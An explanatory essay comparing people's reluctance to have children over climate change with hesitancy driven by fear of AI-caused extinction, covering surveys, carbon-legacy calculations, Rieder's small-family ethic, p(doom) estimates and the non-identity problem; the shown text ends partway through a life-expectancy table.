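# Deciding against children over fears of AI, compared with the climate case

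## Who hesitates to have children over climate change or AI, and how many

Most people who decide against having children say they do not want any, cannot afford them or have not met the right partner. Some say they expect the future to be bad, and fear of climate change is the best-studied example. In early 2019 the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez asked in public whether it was still all right to have children, and researchers in several countries have since tried to count the people who share that doubt. A newer worry is about artificial intelligence (AI), which some of the people who build it think could wipe out humanity.

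Climate-driven reluctance means wanting fewer children or none, or being unsure about having them, because of climate change. AI-doom hesitancy is the same reluctance caused by fear that AI will kill humanity or permanently disempower it, leaving people alive but with no say in what happens to them. Neither term implies a final decision. Climate-driven reluctance, for example, includes both a mother who stops at two children because of the climate and a student who has only begun to wonder about having any.

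Three arguments can lead people to decide against having children, and many people hold more than one without separating them. The first is that a new child would add to the harm. A child in a rich country will cause greenhouse gas emissions for a lifetime, and the bioethicist Travis Rieder argues that this gives people a moral reason to keep their families small. The second is that the child would suffer, whether from living in a hotter and more dangerous world or from dying early. The third is that refusing to have children can put pressure on politicians. Members of the British group BirthStrike took this approach from 2019, when they declared that they would have no children because of the ecological crisis.

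The systematic review *Climate change, mental health, and reproductive decision-making* covered thirteen studies from 2012 to 2022, mostly from richer countries, and found four themes in the reasons people gave for their decisions about having children. Uncertainty about an unborn child's future, worry about overpopulation and overconsumption, and political sentiment correspond roughly to the three arguments. The fourth theme is whether a family can feed itself. A farming household with failing harvests may want fewer children because there is less food, or more children to help with the work.

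### The 2021 survey of 10,000 young people

The best-known figure for reluctance to have children over climate change is 39%. It comes from *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, a thousand in each of ten countries. They were recruited through the market-research company Kantar, which has an online panel that anyone can join. Kantar opened the survey to panel members between 18 May and 7 June 2021 and told them how long it would take but not its topic, so people who cared about the climate had no special reason to start it. Of the 15,543 who began, 10,000 finished. Kantar filled quotas for age, gender and region, and the researchers weighted the answers to match each country's population on all three. Avaaz, an online campaigning organisation, paid for the survey and arranged the data collection but took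 no part in the analysis or writing.

The item on children is very short. In Hickman and colleagues' *Poll Questions* it comes under the heading "Does climate change make you think any of the following?" and reads "I'm hesitant to have children". Respondents could answer yes, no or prefer not to say. Across the ten countries 39.1% said yes, 57.0% said no and 3.9% preferred not to say. Country by country, these were the shares who said yes to that statement and to the next one on the list:

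| Country | "I'm hesitant to have children" | "Humanity is doomed" |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 47.6% | 67.3% |
| Philippines | 47.3% | 73.3% |
| Australia | 43.2% | 50.4% |
| Finland | 42.2% | 43.1% |
| India | 40.7% | 74.0% |
| UK | 37.8% | 51.0% |
| France | 36.7% | 48.0% |
| Portugal | 36.5% | 61.6% |
| USA | 35.6% | 45.7% |
| Nigeria | 23.2% | 42.2% |
| All ten | 39.1% | 55.7% |

Seven of the ten countries fall between 35% and 44%, with Nigeria well below and Brazil and the Philippines somewhat above. Worry about the climate does not explain the order very well. After several years of bad wildfires, young Portuguese were the most worried in the richer countries, but young Finns were more hesitant to have children. The overall 39% gives each country equal weight, so Finland counts for as much as India, and Hickman and colleagues warn that it does not represent the world's youth.

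The larger problem is that a yes can mean very different things. A 16-year-old who has never thought seriously about children and a 25-year-old who has just called off plans for a baby can both answer yes. Hickman and colleagues chose yes/no questions to find out whether respondents had a thought, not how strong it was, and they concede that this format can exaggerate agreement. They also didn't ask whether respondents had wanted children, how many they had wanted, or what else was on their minds.

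Psychologists who study these decisions distinguish between the desire for children, the intention to have them, and what people go on to do. A desire is what someone hopes for, and an intention is what they plan after considering what is achievable. Being "hesitant" falls somewhere around desire and intention, and a new partner, a lost job or a change of heart can still affect whether someone has a child. The 39% is therefore the share of young people whom climate change makes doubtful about having children, not a forecast of the share who will have none.

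### How the number moves with the question

The same question can produce very different results with different respondents. In *Hope and Fear*, L'Engle, Sahoo and colleagues (2026) put the same yes/no question to students in their first two years at a Jesuit university in northern California in autumn 2022, and 56% said yes, compared with 36% of the Americans in the 2021 survey. Only 17% of the students invited took part, and 78% of those were women. Their other answers suggest that people can say yes lightly. Six in ten agreed that humanity was doomed, but fewer than one in ten said that thinking about the climate had disturbed their sleep, studies or social life on at least half the days of the previous two weeks.

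Avaaz's foundation also paid for a much larger American survey. For *Climate emotions, thoughts, and plans among US adolescents and young adults*, Lewandowski, Clayton and colleagues (2024) surveyed 15,793 people aged 16 to 25 from every state between July and November 2023. Of these, 52.3% said that climate change made them hesitant to have children. Among those old enough to vote, 62.5% of Democrats and 37.9% of Republicans said so.

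Some of the rise from 36% of young Americans in 2021 to 52% in 2023 may be real, but the two surveys used different methods. For the 2023 survey, Lewandowski and colleagues replaced the yes/no answer with a five-point scale, counted everyone who chose "moderately" or above, and drew and weighted their sample differently. They advise caution about the comparison. Neither survey used a random sample. Such problems are common in this field. In *Scoping review*, Rodney-Wolf, Eisenschmidt and Schmitz (2026) compared 51 studies of climate anxiety and worry in the young and found prevalence estimates from 18% to 90%, a range they attribute to inconsistent definitions and measures.

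Pollsters get much lower figures when they ask people for their reasons. In April 2026 the Harris Poll questioned 629 Americans aged 18 to 45 who wanted no children, wanted no more, or were unsure. Credit Karma, a personal-finance company, commissioned the poll, which may help explain why most questions were about money. According to Credit Karma's *Young Americans say parenthood now feels like a choice*, 10% named climate change or the environment, and 22% named the kind of world their child would grow up in. In the version that ran in the Miami Herald, 61% said finances had led them to delay, limit or reconsider having children.

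The share citing climate was lower still in an earlier Pew Research Center survey of childless adults under 50 who thought they were unlikely to have children. World Economic Forum's *Why Americans don't want kids* (2021) reports that 5% of them cited climate change and the environment, while 56% simply did not want children. Not wanting children was again the most common reason among the under-50s in Pew Research Center (2024), at 57%. The Independent's *Why Gen Z Americans feel so guilty about having children* reports from the same 2024 study that childless adults under 50 were four times as likely as those over 50 to count climate as a factor.

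The figures of 39% and 52% and those of 5% and 10% can all be correct because the surveys asked different questions of different groups. Hickman and Lewandowski named climate change in the question and asked whether it had a certain effect. The Harris and Pew polls treated it as one possible reason among others, such as rent, careers and the lack of a partner, and asked only people who were already doubtful or decided. Someone can hesitate because of the climate without counting it among the reasons that settled the matter. *Are environmental concerns deterring people from having children?* (Powdthavee, Oswald and Lockwood, 2024) cites a Chinese study in which young, educated people worried a good deal about their potential children's lives in a changed climate but ranked this concern far below family income among the influences on their choice.

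Polls that ask people for their reasons are the better guide to how many have changed their plans because of climate change, though they too need careful reading. Schneider-Mayerson and Leong (2020), in *Eco-reproductive concerns in the age of climate change*, complain that the press often misreports these polls, and a 2018 poll for the New York Times shows how easily this happens. By their account, worry about the climate was cited by 11% of the childless people who did not want children or were unsure, and by 33% of the people who had or expected fewer children than they thought ideal. *Climate change, mental health, and reproductive decision-making* gives the 33% as the figure for the childless group, three times the share Schneider-Mayerson and Leong report. Their reading is probably the right one.

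### Fear for the child outweighs guilt about its emissions

Hardly any of these polls distinguish between the harm a child would cause and the harm it would suffer. Schneider-Mayerson and Leong asked about each separately in a survey of 607 Americans aged 27 to 45. Of the respondents, 59.8% were very or extremely concerned about the lifetime carbon footprint of a child they had or might have, and 96.5% were very or extremely concerned about that child's wellbeing in a changed climate.

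These percentages can't be generalised to the public. Ten climate thinkers, activists and organisations shared the link on social media, and the survey was open only to people who were already alarmed about climate change and connecting it with their own decisions about children. Nine in ten called themselves liberal or very liberal, and 88% were white. The researchers did not ask these two questions of the third of the sample who had firmly decided against children, because they expected those answers to be less reliable. That leaves parents, people planning to have children and the undecided. The people missing may well be those whom the footprint argument had persuaded not to have children, so the gap between 60% and 97% could be somewhat too wide.

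Still, the gap is large, and the written answers help to explain it. A mother in Minnesota said she had decided against a third child partly because she had read that not reproducing was the best thing a person could do about their emissions. Others rejected that idea, including a pregnant doctoral candidate in New York, who objected that it loaded onto individuals a problem whose causes were "large-scale, systemic". People can worry about what a child will live through without settling that dispute. In the 2026 Harris answers, more people also named the world a child would inherit than named the environment, although concern about that world covers many fears besides climate.

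### Do the worried have fewer children?

Only studies that follow people over time can answer this, and there are few. Powdthavee and colleagues used a British panel survey to track 1,972 childless adults for six years, starting in 2012–2014. About 24% had a first child in that time. People with greener habits, such as flying less, buying recycled paper or switching off lights, were less likely to have one. Scoring one standard deviation higher on these habits was associated with a 2.5 percentage point lower chance of having a child. The estimated chance was 19% for people at the greenest extreme and 29% for those at the least green, but only about 3% of the sample were at these extremes.

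Opinions about climate change, by contrast, did not reliably predict whether people went on to have children. Those who thought the danger was serious had children at about the same rate as those who thought it exaggerated, once the researchers controlled for age, income, marriage and other factors. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that actions are a better sign of commitment than stated views. That is possible, but people who cycle to work and avoid flying may also differ in other ways, such as in how much they value their independence, and might have had fewer children anyway.

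German data give even less support to the idea that worry lowers births. In *Too worried about the environment to have children?*, Peters, Striessnig and colleagues (2025) followed people born between 1965 and 2000, using answers about environmental concern from every year between 1984 and 2020. Overall, they found no significant link between concern and whether or when people became parents, or how many children they had by 40. Concerned people in the older birth cohorts were less likely to become parents, contrary to what newspaper stories about Generation Z would suggest. But the youngest people in the study were only 20 when the data ended.

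The same is true of the young people who answered Hickman's item in 2021, who are now in their twenties or just past thirty and have yet to have most of their children. Studies of stated wishes tend to find some effect. *From conception to care*, another systematic review, reports that high concern about climate change goes with lower fertility intentions, especially in European studies. A survey of women, *The association between women's climate change anxiety, awareness of maternal–fetal health impacts*, found only a weak relationship between climate anxiety and the desire to avoid pregnancy. The evidence so far supports little more than a modest effect on intentions, and the effect on births is uncertain.

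### AI: lost jobs, or extinction

Worries about AI and children come in two largely unrelated forms, and the more familiar one is about work. In 2025 the computer scientist Subhash Kak predicted that births would fall because AI would leave children without jobs when they grew up. Credit Karma's *How AI is reshaping how parents think about their kids’ futures* reports a Harris Poll of 921 American parents of schoolchildren, in which 69% said that AI had made thinking about their child's career more stressful, though 75% also believed it would open up careers that do not exist yet. These parents were talking about children they already had, so the 69% does not measure how many people will have fewer children.

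Kak's prediction has a known mechanism. Powdthavee and colleagues, summarising earlier work by demographers, note that rising unemployment can dissuade people from having children. But it mostly affects when people have children, and rarely how many a generation ends up having. Permanent mass unemployment might be different, because couples could not wait it out.

Couples who fear that AI will leave their child without a career still expect the child to grow up, and they can save money or hope that governments will support people without work. Savings would not help if AI caused human extinction, and couples who fear this expect their child to die along with everyone else, perhaps before finishing school.

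AI researchers use the term p(doom) for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collects several of these estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Sceptics such as Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, regard the danger as negligible.

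These numbers do not all measure the same thing. Hinton's refers to extinction, while Amodei's could include disasters that most people survive. Some estimates are conditional. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), expects humanity to lose control for good if companies build superintelligence without better methods than they have now. No one can calculate a p(doom) the way an insurer calculates the risk of fire, because there are no past cases to count. Axios explains that people inside an AI company can use 10% to mean they are enormously uncertain about a technology without precedent. People outside tend to hear it as they would hear a one-in-ten chance that their plane will crash.

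In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned with a post on X that accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the odds of extinction within the next decade above 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Some readers thought his statements were a blunder, while others thought they were marketing for Anthropic, which was a few weeks away from a stock-market flotation that could value it at $2 trillion. Geoffrey Hinton and others had given similar warnings for years, but to a much smaller audience.

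For people deciding whether to have children, the timing of a risk matters as much as its probability. Hubinger's estimate implies a short AI timeline, meaning a forecast that AI will soon far exceed human abilities. A baby born in the month of that post would turn ten within the period it covers. Climate projections seldom place the worst effects that soon.

The 110 million views don't show how many people believe the warning, let alone how many have changed their plans. The climate surveys don't show this either. Hickman and Lewandowski asked only about climate change. Pew Research Center offered "concerns about the state of the world, other than the environment" as a reason for not having children, which respondents afraid of AI would probably have chosen, but so would those afraid of war or political collapse. Nobody can say whether climate change or AI makes more people hesitate to have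 children, or by how much, until a pollster asks the same people the same question about each.

Polls on whether people expect AI to end humanity would be a poor guide to how many hesitate to have children because of it. In the 2021 survey of ten countries, 55.7% of respondents said climate change made them think humanity was doomed, but only 39.1% said it made them hesitant to have children. So at least about one in six thought humanity was doomed but did not report this hesitancy. In India, the figure was at least about one in three.

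## The harm a new child would do: Travis Rieder's small-family ethic

People who limit their families because of a child's emissions can draw on a detailed philosophical case. Rieder (2016), in *Toward a Small Family Ethic*, argues that people in rich countries need a good reason for having a child and a better one for each child after that. He works at Johns Hopkins University and has a daughter. Throughout the book he concedes points to his opponents, including some he thinks are wrong, to see how much of his argument still holds.

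### From population to a moral burden

Total emissions are the number of people multiplied by what each of them emits, so the world can reduce the total by lowering either. Rieder thought it was doing far too little to lower emissions per person. By one calculation he cites, they would have to fall by 1.2% a year just to hold the total steady while the population grew. Lower birth rates looked more promising. A 2010 study estimated that a modest drop would, by 2100, cut annual carbon emissions by an amount equal to more than half of what the world emitted in 2013. Health care, schooling and contraception for the poorest could lower birth rates without coercion.

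That is a case for government action, but it doesn't yet establish what any couple should do. To address that question, Rieder uses the carbon legacy, the share of descendants' future emissions attributed to a parent. Murtaugh and Schlax, in *Reproduction and the carbon legacies of individuals*, put it at 9,441 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each American child, 5.7 times what the parent emits in a lifetime. By this measure, having a child adds far more emissions than anything else most people do.

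Rieder nevertheless concedes that one birth does not significantly change the harm from climate change. At the rate he gives for global emissions, over 30 billion tonnes a year, the world emits 9,441 tonnes in about ten seconds. He could have disputed the point using an estimate by the philosopher John Nolt, but he finds it too crude to rely on. Nolt estimated that an average American's lifetime emissions cause the suffering or death of one or two people. By that estimate, a child's carbon legacy would add roughly six to twelve more.

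Rieder therefore has to explain how an act can be wrong when it changes nothing that matters. In his everyday example, most people think they ought to recycle a bottle when the recycling bin is next to the rubbish bin, although one bottle has no real effect on the waste problem. If they are right, some duties don't depend on results. Rieder proposes a duty not to contribute to massive, systematic harms, and illustrates it with a junior scientist who does basic research for a murderous regime. She builds no weapons and nobody could trace a death to her, but her work supports a system that kills. In his view, parents do something similar when they add another high emitter to the world.

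Rieder also appeals to fairness. When he wrote, an average American emitted about 17 tonnes a year and an average person in Niger emitted 0.1. At those rates, two American children would emit 34 tonnes a year between them and seven children in Niger would emit 0.7, yet the poor suffer first from climate change. He also cites a duty to protect one's own child from harm, which means considering the child as a new victim as well as a new emitter.

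Under a strict reading, these duties might forbid having children at all. Rieder rejects that conclusion, drawing on Bernard Williams's argument that people lose their integrity if morality makes them abandon the projects that give their lives meaning. For many people a child is such a project, so Rieder thinks nobody has a strict duty to stay childless. He doubts that the same defence covers a second child, which only enlarges the family of someone who is already a parent.

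Many people would answer that they have a moral right to decide how many children to have. Rieder suspects that other people's interests limit this right, but he can't prove it, so he grants the right in full. He then argues that the right doesn't settle the matter, because people can have a "right to do wrong". For example, someone may have the right to spend a fortune entirely on their own pleasure, but others can still think that person ought to have given some of it away.

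Rieder argues that prospective parents still bear a moral burden, which is weaker than an obligation. Nobody may force or even demand compliance, but parents owe a justification, and those who have none act badly. A couple's longing for a child is usually justification enough, but having a baby because it seems to be the next thing to do is not. Rieder finds a second child hard to justify and has "real trouble" thinking of good reasons for a third, though he sets no fixed limit.

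### Carrots for the poor, sticks for the rich

Rieder also worked with Colin Hickey and Jake Earl of Georgetown University on proposals to lower birth rates. According to WBGO's *Should We Be Having Kids In The Age Of Climate Change?*, the proposals for poor countries include incentives, such as paying women to refill their birth control, and media campaigns modelled on soap operas in Latin America, Asia and Africa that wove family planning into their plots. Rich countries would scrap tax breaks for children and charge new parents a penalty that would rise with income and perhaps with each further child. Rieder compares the penalty to a carbon tax, since parents enjoy the child while everyone else bears part of the harm.

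Kukla, a philosopher at Georgetown, worries that such policies would stigmatise large families, especially those of poor and minority women. Kukla also doubts that the penalty could be fair. A penalty high enough to stop the rich would be coercive. If it were lower, rich people would pay it, and having children would become much easier for them than for everyone else. A penalty that rises with income reduces this problem, but a family with savings can still afford a penalty that would ruin a family without them.

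The incentives for poor countries are hard to reconcile with Rieder's own figures. If seven children in Niger emit 0.7 tonnes a year between them, paying their mother to have fewer does almost nothing for the climate, unless the country grows rich on fossil fuels. Shonali Pachauri makes the related complaint that scholars who want slower population growth have rarely considered how much people differ or what fairness requires. Rieder does consider fairness at length, which makes the proposal odder.

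### What the carbon legacy counts

Rieder sets aside the size of a child's effect early in the book but relies on it later. A duty that covers both bottles and babies would be trivial unless bigger contributions needed better reasons, and he says they do. He points out that having a child adds nearly 10,000 times as much to emissions as a flight from Washington to Paris. The strength of the moral burden therefore depends a good deal on whether the figure of 9,441 tonnes per child is correct.

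Murtaugh and Schlax assign a parent half of each child's emissions, a quarter of each grandchild's, an eighth of each great-grandchild's, and so on. Suppose everyone emits 1,200 tonnes in a lifetime and every descendant has two children. One child adds 600 tonnes to the parent's total. The two grandchildren add 300 each and the four great-grandchildren add 150 each, so each of those generations also adds 600. If emissions per person never change, the total grows by 600 tonnes a generation without limit.

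The parent's total is finite if emissions per person fall by the same fraction each generation. If each generation emits half as much per person as the one before, the total is 600 + 300 + 150 and so on, which approaches 1,200 tonnes. If emissions fall by only a tenth each generation, it approaches 6,000 tonnes. In general, the total approaches 600 tonnes divided by the fraction by which emissions fall.

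Murtaugh and Schlax get a finite answer even with constant emissions per person because they use United Nations projections in which American women come to have 1.85 children each, so every generation is roughly a tenth smaller than the last. The child's own contribution is half of an American's lifetime emissions, or about 820 tonnes, so grandchildren and later descendants account for more than nine-tenths of the 9,441 tonnes. In their optimistic case, emissions per person fall steadily to half a tonne a year by 2100 and stay there, and the carbon legacy of an American child drops to 562 tonnes. In their pessimistic case, it is 12,730 tonnes.

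Rieder makes two small mistakes in reporting these results. He says that the optimistic case ends in net-zero emissions, and that forgoing a child saves more than 20 times as much as six green habits combined, such as driving less and recycling. The habits save 488 tonnes over a lifetime, so the ratio is about 19. He is right that even 562 tonnes is more than 488. If anything, that comparison understates the gap, because the 488 figure assumes that a better car or fridge will keep saving as much as it does today for 80 years, even as the economy gets cleaner.

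The figure became famous in another form. Wynes and Nicholas (2017), in *The climate mitigation gap*, ranked ways of cutting personal emissions and put having one fewer child far ahead, at 58.6 tonnes a year. Living without a car saved 2.4 tonnes, and avoiding one return flight across the Atlantic saved 1.6. They took the child's figure from Murtaugh and Schlax. Dividing the constant-emissions legacy for three countries by the parent's life expectancy, then taking the average, reproduces it. The same sum with the optimistic legacies gives a very different answer:

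| Country | Parent's life expectancy (years) | Legacy per child, constant emissions | Per year of parent's life | Legacy per child, optimistic case | Per year of parent's life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 80.2 | 9,441 t | 117.7 t | 562 t | 7.0 t |
| Russia | 72.9 | 2,498 t | 34.3 t | 295 t | 4.0 t |
| Japan | 85.6 | 2,026 t | 23.7 t | 233 t | 2.7 t |
| Average | | | 58.6 t | | 4.6 t |

The arithmetic is right, but "58.6 tonnes a year" is a misleading description of it. The figure is nearly three times an American's annual emissions in 2005 because it spreads the emissions of centuries of descendants over one parent's lifetime. It also depends on emissions per person never falling, although the same paper gives 2.1 tonnes per person by 2050 as the level needed to keep warming below 2°C. In the optimistic case, having one fewer child still saves the most, but about twice as much as giving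 up a car instead of 24 times as much.

A 2018 comment on their paper, *Corrigendum*, objects that it omits net-zero scenarios and counts the same emissions several times. Each tonne counts once for the person who emits it, again when half is assigned to each parent, and again when a quarter is assigned to each grandparent. This is a serious fault if the aim is to divide up blame, but it matters less if the question is what would happen without the birth, since the descendants would then not exist.

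Some critics say parents bear none of the blame for their children's emissions, because children grow up to make their own choices. One reply, on a University of Edinburgh philosophy blog, is that parents in rich countries can predict how their children will live, but not that a child will turn to crime. That seems right, but predictable emissions don't make having a child morally the same as buying a sports car. Olsaretti (2025), in *My Child Whose Emissions*, argues that wasteful consumption is wrong because it exceeds a person's fair share of carbon, while having children, at least up to a certain number, need not. On this view, having a child is wrong, if ever, only when others are failing to do their part and prospective parents have strong reason to make up for it.

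### Falling emissions, and the price of an offset

Emissions in rich countries have been falling. The Dominion Post (2024) reports that between 1973 and 2022 they fell by 38% per person in the United States and by about 60% in the United Kingdom. At those rates, emissions per person fall over a thirty-year generation by roughly a quarter in the United States and by rather more than two-fifths in the United Kingdom. In the worked example, the American rate would give a carbon legacy of about 2,400 tonnes and the British rate about 1,400. Murtaugh and Schlax's use of constant emissions as their main case was understandable in 2009, when most experts expected emissions to rise for decades, but it now looks much too gloomy as a forecast for a child born in either country.

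Kimberly Nicholas, who co-wrote the paper that gave the 58.6-tonne figure, no longer thinks climate efforts should focus on family size. The Flame's *What makes a family* (2022) quotes her as saying that "population is actually irrelevant to solving the climate crisis" in the time available. In an interview with Samuel (2021), she explained that the world had a decade to halve its emissions. Samuel raised an objection from the charity Founders Pledge, that stricter climate policy will limit what future generations can emit, and Nicholas accepted part of it.

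Her point about timing is strong. Over the next ten years, a couple who decide against a baby today avoid at most ten years of one child's emissions, and most of the carbon legacy falls in the next century or later. This doesn't refute the 2010 study that Rieder cites, because lower birth rates could make little difference by 2030 and still produce the study's large savings by 2100. But if governments cut emissions as quickly as Nicholas wants, there will be far less left for smaller families to save.

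Parents can also offset a child's emissions by paying someone else to avoid or remove an equal amount of carbon dioxide. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Please Don't Give Up On Having Kids Because Of Climate Change* that offsetting a child costs little, and that people who forgo children for the climate's sake will probably make things worse. The cost depends on the size of the child's carbon legacy. At an assumed $50 a tonne, a parent would pay about $28,000 to offset 562 tonnes and about $472,000 to offset 9,441.

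Rieder doubts that most people could afford to offset a child, but he has the larger figure in mind. He also distrusts offsets because a tree holds carbon for decades or centuries and releases it when it rots, whereas the carbon in coal and oil had been underground for millions of years. This is a good objection to planting trees but a weak one to replacing a coal plant early or storing carbon dioxide permanently underground. Rieder accepts that having a child and offsetting it is much better than just having the child. Little of the burden remains for a well-off couple with a sound offset.

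### Does a birth add to the danger from AI?

The carbon argument works because nearly everyone in a rich country burns fossil fuels, so parents can expect their child to do the same. A child is unlikely to help build a dangerous AI, because only a handful of companies develop the most powerful systems and very few people ever work for one. Parents with a short AI timeline have even less reason to worry about this, because they expect the decisive years to be over before a baby born now could work on AI. Over a longer period, a larger population would supply more AI researchers, but some of them would work on making AI safe, and nobody can say whether the extra researchers would increase or reduce the danger overall.

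At one of Rieder's talks, a student asked what if a child someone decided not to have would have solved climate change. WBGO reports that he replied that the chances were slim and that people shouldn't value children as a means to an end. The chance that a particular baby will grow up to cause an AI catastrophe is just as slim.

Rieder's duty not to contribute to massive harms applies to AI, but through people's jobs and spending. If AI companies are endangering everyone, his junior scientist could just as well be one of their researchers. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is the sort of act that would follow from this duty. Customers contribute less, but paying for a chatbot helps fund the next model in roughly the way that buying factory-farmed meat, another of Rieder's examples, helps keep the farms in business.

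Some safety researchers defend staying at AI companies with an argument like the one in Williams's example of George, which Rieder retells. George, a chemist who detests chemical weapons, can take a job developing them and so keep out a colleague who would push the work ahead much faster. Rieder's duty counts against the researchers' staying, but other considerations can outweigh it, and lowering the risk of extinction would be a weighty one. The duty is also less certain here than in the climate case. Climate change is already harming people, while an AI catastrophe is a forecast, and someone with a very low p(doom) has little reason to think they are contributing to anything terrible. Whoever is right, a person who left the company and cancelled their AI subscription could have four children without breaching this duty on account of AI.

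The closest AI counterpart to the carbon argument is that children take time and money that could go to AI safety. Suppose a researcher believes that work on AI safety can make a difference for ten more years, and that a child would take up a fifth of their working time for five of those years. They would lose one year of work out of ten. If only five years remain, they would lose one out of five, so a shorter AI timeline makes the argument stronger. A shorter timeline also makes waiting easier, since someone aged thirty can put off having a child for five years with less risk than for ten.

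This loss doesn't multiply through grandchildren as a carbon legacy does, and it affects far fewer people. Rieder's duty is meant to bind even people whose contribution makes no difference, but this argument applies only to those whose work or donations would make a difference. It also applies to more than children, since a donor who accepts it has to justify a large house or expensive holidays too.

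The answer Rieder takes from Williams works at least as well here. If a longed-for first child is justified despite thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide, it is hard to see why a year of lost work should rule it out. Some people would also work worse, or leave the field, if they gave up a child they badly wanted. Parenthood can also strengthen commitment as well as compete with it. Becky Whitley, a campaigner with the American group Moms Clean Air Force, said that becoming a mother was what made her care about the climate, though one campaigner's experience is weak evidence about AI researchers. For the few whose work would be hard to replace, the lost time still matters, but it bears more on when to have a child and how to share the care than on whether to have one.

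## The harm a child would suffer: a warmer world or a life cut short by AI

People who hesitate to have children because of the climate mostly fear for the child. When Ocasio-Cortez raised the question in 2019, she told her Instagram followers that "the lives of children are going to be very difficult". An essay in the London Review of Books quotes her and adds that a child born now will live on a hotter planet than any earlier civilisation knew. Rieder raises the same concern when he points out that a new child is also a new victim.

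The AI argument is simpler. If AI wipes out humanity in the 2030s, every child born this year will die young, and a couple who have no child will have spared one person that death. Someone who sees a high risk of AI wiping out humanity soon can reach this conclusion without considering how the child would affect other people.

The climate and AI arguments both assume that not having a child protects somebody, but if the child never exists, it is hard to say whom the parents have protected.

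### Can parents wrong a child by having it?

The philosopher Derek Parfit made this puzzle famous as the non-identity problem. *The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a person comes from one particular egg and sperm, so a couple who conceive even slightly later will almost certainly have a different child. They can't give this year's child a better life by waiting, because that child would then never exist.

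In one of Parfit's examples, a community uses up its natural resources instead of conserving them. People live slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that. But the choice affects who has children with whom, and when, so the people who live in the worse times would never have existed if the community had conserved. As long as their lives are worth living, the choice makes none of them worse off. Most people still think it was wrong. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out two other beliefs people tend to hold that together contradict this judgment: an act is wrong only if it makes things worse for someone, and giving a person a flawed life worth having doesn't make things worse for them if they could have had no other.

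A life is worth living if the good in it outweighs the bad for the person living it. This is a low standard, and a child born in a rich country today will almost certainly meet it, even with more heatwaves, fires and floods. A child who has five happy years and then dies without warning probably meets it too. If an act is wrong only when it makes someone worse off, neither child was wronged by being born. The argument that having a child harms the child then holds only if the child's life would contain more bad than good, as it might in a famine or under an AI that kept people alive in misery.

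Many philosophers respond by dropping the idea that a wrong needs a victim. On the total theory, the best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing, whoever enjoys it. The theory explains why the community should have conserved, but it doesn't help people who want a reason to stay childless, because a happy child adds to the total. *Against anti-natalism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes roughly this view and tells prospective parents to think first of their own happiness and then, a distant second, of the good their children would get from being alive.

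One can accept this without concluding that couples owe it to possible children to have them. The philosopher Jan Narveson said that morality favours "making people happy" but is "neutral" about "making happy people". Many people share that view and also think it wrong to create someone whose life will be miserable. For them, the risk of misery counts against having a child, but the prospect of happiness creates no duty to have one.

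Other philosophers argue that an act can harm or wrong a person without leaving them worse off. Parents might then wrong a child by exposing it to terrible suffering, even if its life were good on the whole. This view risks condemning all parents, since every child suffers and eventually dies. One way to avoid this is to require something more than a life that is good on the whole, such as a reasonable chance of growing up. Most children in rich countries would have that chance however much the climate warms. A child with an even chance of dying at five might not, so the AI form of the argument is stronger here than the climate form.

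The non-identity problem doesn't excuse AI companies, because a company whose system killed a five-year-old would have made things far worse for a child who already existed.

### A childhood without a future

In an online discussion among people who follow AI risk closely, someone who had always wanted children asked whether there was still time to have them. They had planned to act as if the world would survive, because their choices would matter most if it did. This became harder as they approached the age for starting a family. They feared that their children would suffer and that they, as the parent, would be to blame, and they expected to grieve from the day a child was born. They also doubted that a child with no future could be truly happy.

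Several parents thought this last point was wrong about children. One, who had a toddler, remembered enjoying books and games as a child without thinking about the future. The firmest reply came from someone who was expecting a child that year and had worked for about four years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers are among the most pessimistic about AI. They found the idea offensive to young children, whose daily lives matter as much as an adult's. Their choice to have a child is useful evidence because a low p(doom) can't explain it. But it is only one case, and colleagues who had decided against children may have been less willing to say so.

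Another parent expected most AI catastrophes to kill quickly, which would limit a child's suffering, but this is a guess. In an engineered pandemic or a slow loss of food and power, children would have time to become ill and frightened.

Another reply asked whether the questioner would have refused to have children when about half of them died before adulthood. Someone else pointed out that those deaths were largely independent, whereas AI would kill all of a couple's children or none. Suppose each of a couple's two children has a 50% chance of dying. If the risks are independent, the couple have a 25% chance of losing both and a 50% chance of losing one. If the risk is shared, they have a 50% chance of losing both. Each child's risk is the same either way, so the difference matters only to the parents. Parents in the past also had to live on after a child's death, whereas in an extinction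 the parents would die too, and their suffering would be the dread beforehand.

One respondent had stopped at one child because they now expected advanced AI sooner, having raised their estimate of the chance of it arriving by 2040 from 30% to above 70%. But much of their concern was whether a second child would get in the way of work on AI risk, a worry more about lost time than about the child's welfare.

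The fear feels different to people who already have children. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), a CNN report, describes Molly Kinder, a mother of three in Washington who runs an organisation concerned with AI's effects on jobs. After dropping her children at school one day in September, Kinder read the insiders' warnings of extinction on her phone and stopped in the street. "I immediately reacted to it as a mother," she said. Although she knew the subject professionally, her first thought was that she had to keep her children alive. They would lose decades of life if the warnings came true, and because they already exist, no puzzle about identity makes that loss less real. A couple without children may imagine Kinder's position and feel the same horror, but if they decide not to have a child, no child loses anything.

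### How much life a child can expect

Suppose a child will live 80 years unless AI causes human extinction, and that extinction will come, if at all, when the child is five. If the chance is 10%, the child's expected lifespan is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 5 = 72.5 years. At 50% it is 42.5 years. Each percentage point of risk takes away nine months. A later extinction takes away less:

| Chance of extinction | Expected lifespan if it comes at age 5 | Expected lifespan if it comes at age 20 |
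|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3 years | 79.4 years |
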